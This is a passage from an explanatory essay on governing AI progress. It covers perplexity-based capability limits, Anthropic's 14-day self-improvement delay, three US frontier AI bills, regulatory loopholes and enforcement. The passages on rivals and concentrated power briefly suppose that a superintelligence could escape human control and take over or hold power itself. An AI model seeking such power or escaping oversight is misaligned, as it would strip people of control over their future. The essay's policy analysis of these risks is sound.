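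Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company that wants to pass each limit should first have to show that it has adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop. But without a specific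 limit or an inspector, each company would decide for itself whether it could go further.

The proposed measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

The sum covers all N tokens in the test text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that no laboratory could go below without permission.

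Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so companies could stay within the limit and put more effort into that later stage, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods.

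The measure can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain of 22 points would normally require about 29 times as much effective computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level might therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz adds that different companies' scores on the measure are hard to compare because the companies divide up text differently and train on different data, but he still thinks the measure is useful.

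A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable reasoning models gained capability about half as fast when their perplexity stayed the same as the best downloadable models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent of that rate. If the same held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, five years under a limit would yield about two and a half years' worth of progress.

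Dario Amodei proposed a more direct restraint on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He called for a speed limit on AI and said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is very short, but this kind of rule restricts the feedback loop itself, so it would apply to a narrow AI system that excelled at research but had an unremarkable perplexity.

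None of these proposals would restrict an autopilot, which does not predict text and so has no perplexity to measure. Altman and Brockman took a similar position in an earlier statement with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar". But a dangerous biology model may also fall below the bar.

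### Would the American bills affect narrow systems?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main approach |
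|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations test models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and models have to meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing self-improvement. It would let the government require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the government could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately.

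All three bills are about frontier or advanced AI, so they would almost certainly not apply to the autopilot or the speech recogniser. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's requirements as rules for frontier AI but does not define the term. A definition might resemble the one in California's 2025 frontier AI law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and designed for a wide range of tasks. Omnilingual ASR would meet neither condition.

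The bills would indirectly affect some makers of narrow products. For example, a robotics company that rents a frontier model might have to wait for the next version if the government delayed its release. Because the bills focus on frontier models, they would leave most harms from narrow systems to other laws, such as those on aircraft and medical devices. Those laws work well enough for a faulty autopilot. But the most dangerous narrow system could be a small biology model that anyone can download, and it may have no equivalent regulator.

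### Getting round the rules

A company could avoid falling under a definition by training a model with slightly less computation than the limit, describing an assistant as a collection of tools, or adding an unnecessary human click to make an agent look less autonomous. Customers want agents, so companies have a good reason to try. Tax and drug laws have similar loopholes, which governments handle by updating the rules and giving regulators some discretion. That works less well for AI, because companies may be able to train several new generations of models if a loophole stays open for two years.

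A law that examines one model at a time could also miss a general system made of narrow parts. If a company linked a planner, a programmer, a web browser and a purchasing tool, none of them very general, the combination could do much of what a general agent does. Aguirre favours composite systems in which only the whole is highly general and capable, because people can watch what passes between the parts. But the same parts would work without anyone watching, so regulators would have to assess the finished product as well as the models inside it. A speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would help only with huge systems, since reaching it would take roughly 100,000 of the AI chips in wide use in 2024.

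### Rivals and concentrated power

Even with perfect definitions, a company or a country might break the agreement. OpenAI says that when it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, it did so at a real competitive cost, and it wants shared rules so that careful laboratories do not fall behind. A simple calculation shows what shared rules would need. Cheating does not pay when

chance of getting caught × penalty > chance of getting away with it × gain

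If inspectors would catch four out of five cheaters, the penalty only has to exceed a quarter of the gain to deter cheating. For an ordinary product, a large fine would be enough. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might accept almost any penalty, so inspectors would have to discover the project before it finished. Very large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity, and Aguirre wants security mechanisms in the chips themselves. But as algorithms improved, smaller and less visible projects would gradually become able to build superintelligence.

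Aguirre also disputes that a rival would gain anything from building superintelligence. He argues that a race between the United States and China would only decide which country it takes over first. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, and might stop even without a treaty. But the argument won't persuade a government that expects to stay in control. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep if there were much stronger evidence that nobody could control superintelligence, and hardest to keep if one side thought it had found a way to do so.

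The remaining worry is that limits would give too much power to whoever administers them. Licences usually favour large companies that can afford lawyers and auditors, and a government might exempt its own military. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a safer future as one where "power is broadly distributed". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise prefer resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who builds the AI, over restrictions on who may build it.

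Aguirre shares the concern but thinks superintelligence would concentrate power far more than any licence could, in the company or government that controlled it or in the AI itself. He also doubts that releasing models for anyone to download is the solution, because users can usually strip out the safety measures and free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. He suggests publicly owned AI projects, payments to people whose data train the models, and government funds that hold shares in AI companies.

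A high threshold would leave makers of transcription software, weather models and autopilots free to compete, and only a handful of very rich companies would need permission. But if governments kept lowering it to offset better algorithms, the rules would reach smaller and smaller developers, and the officials who granted permission would gain power over more of the industry each year.
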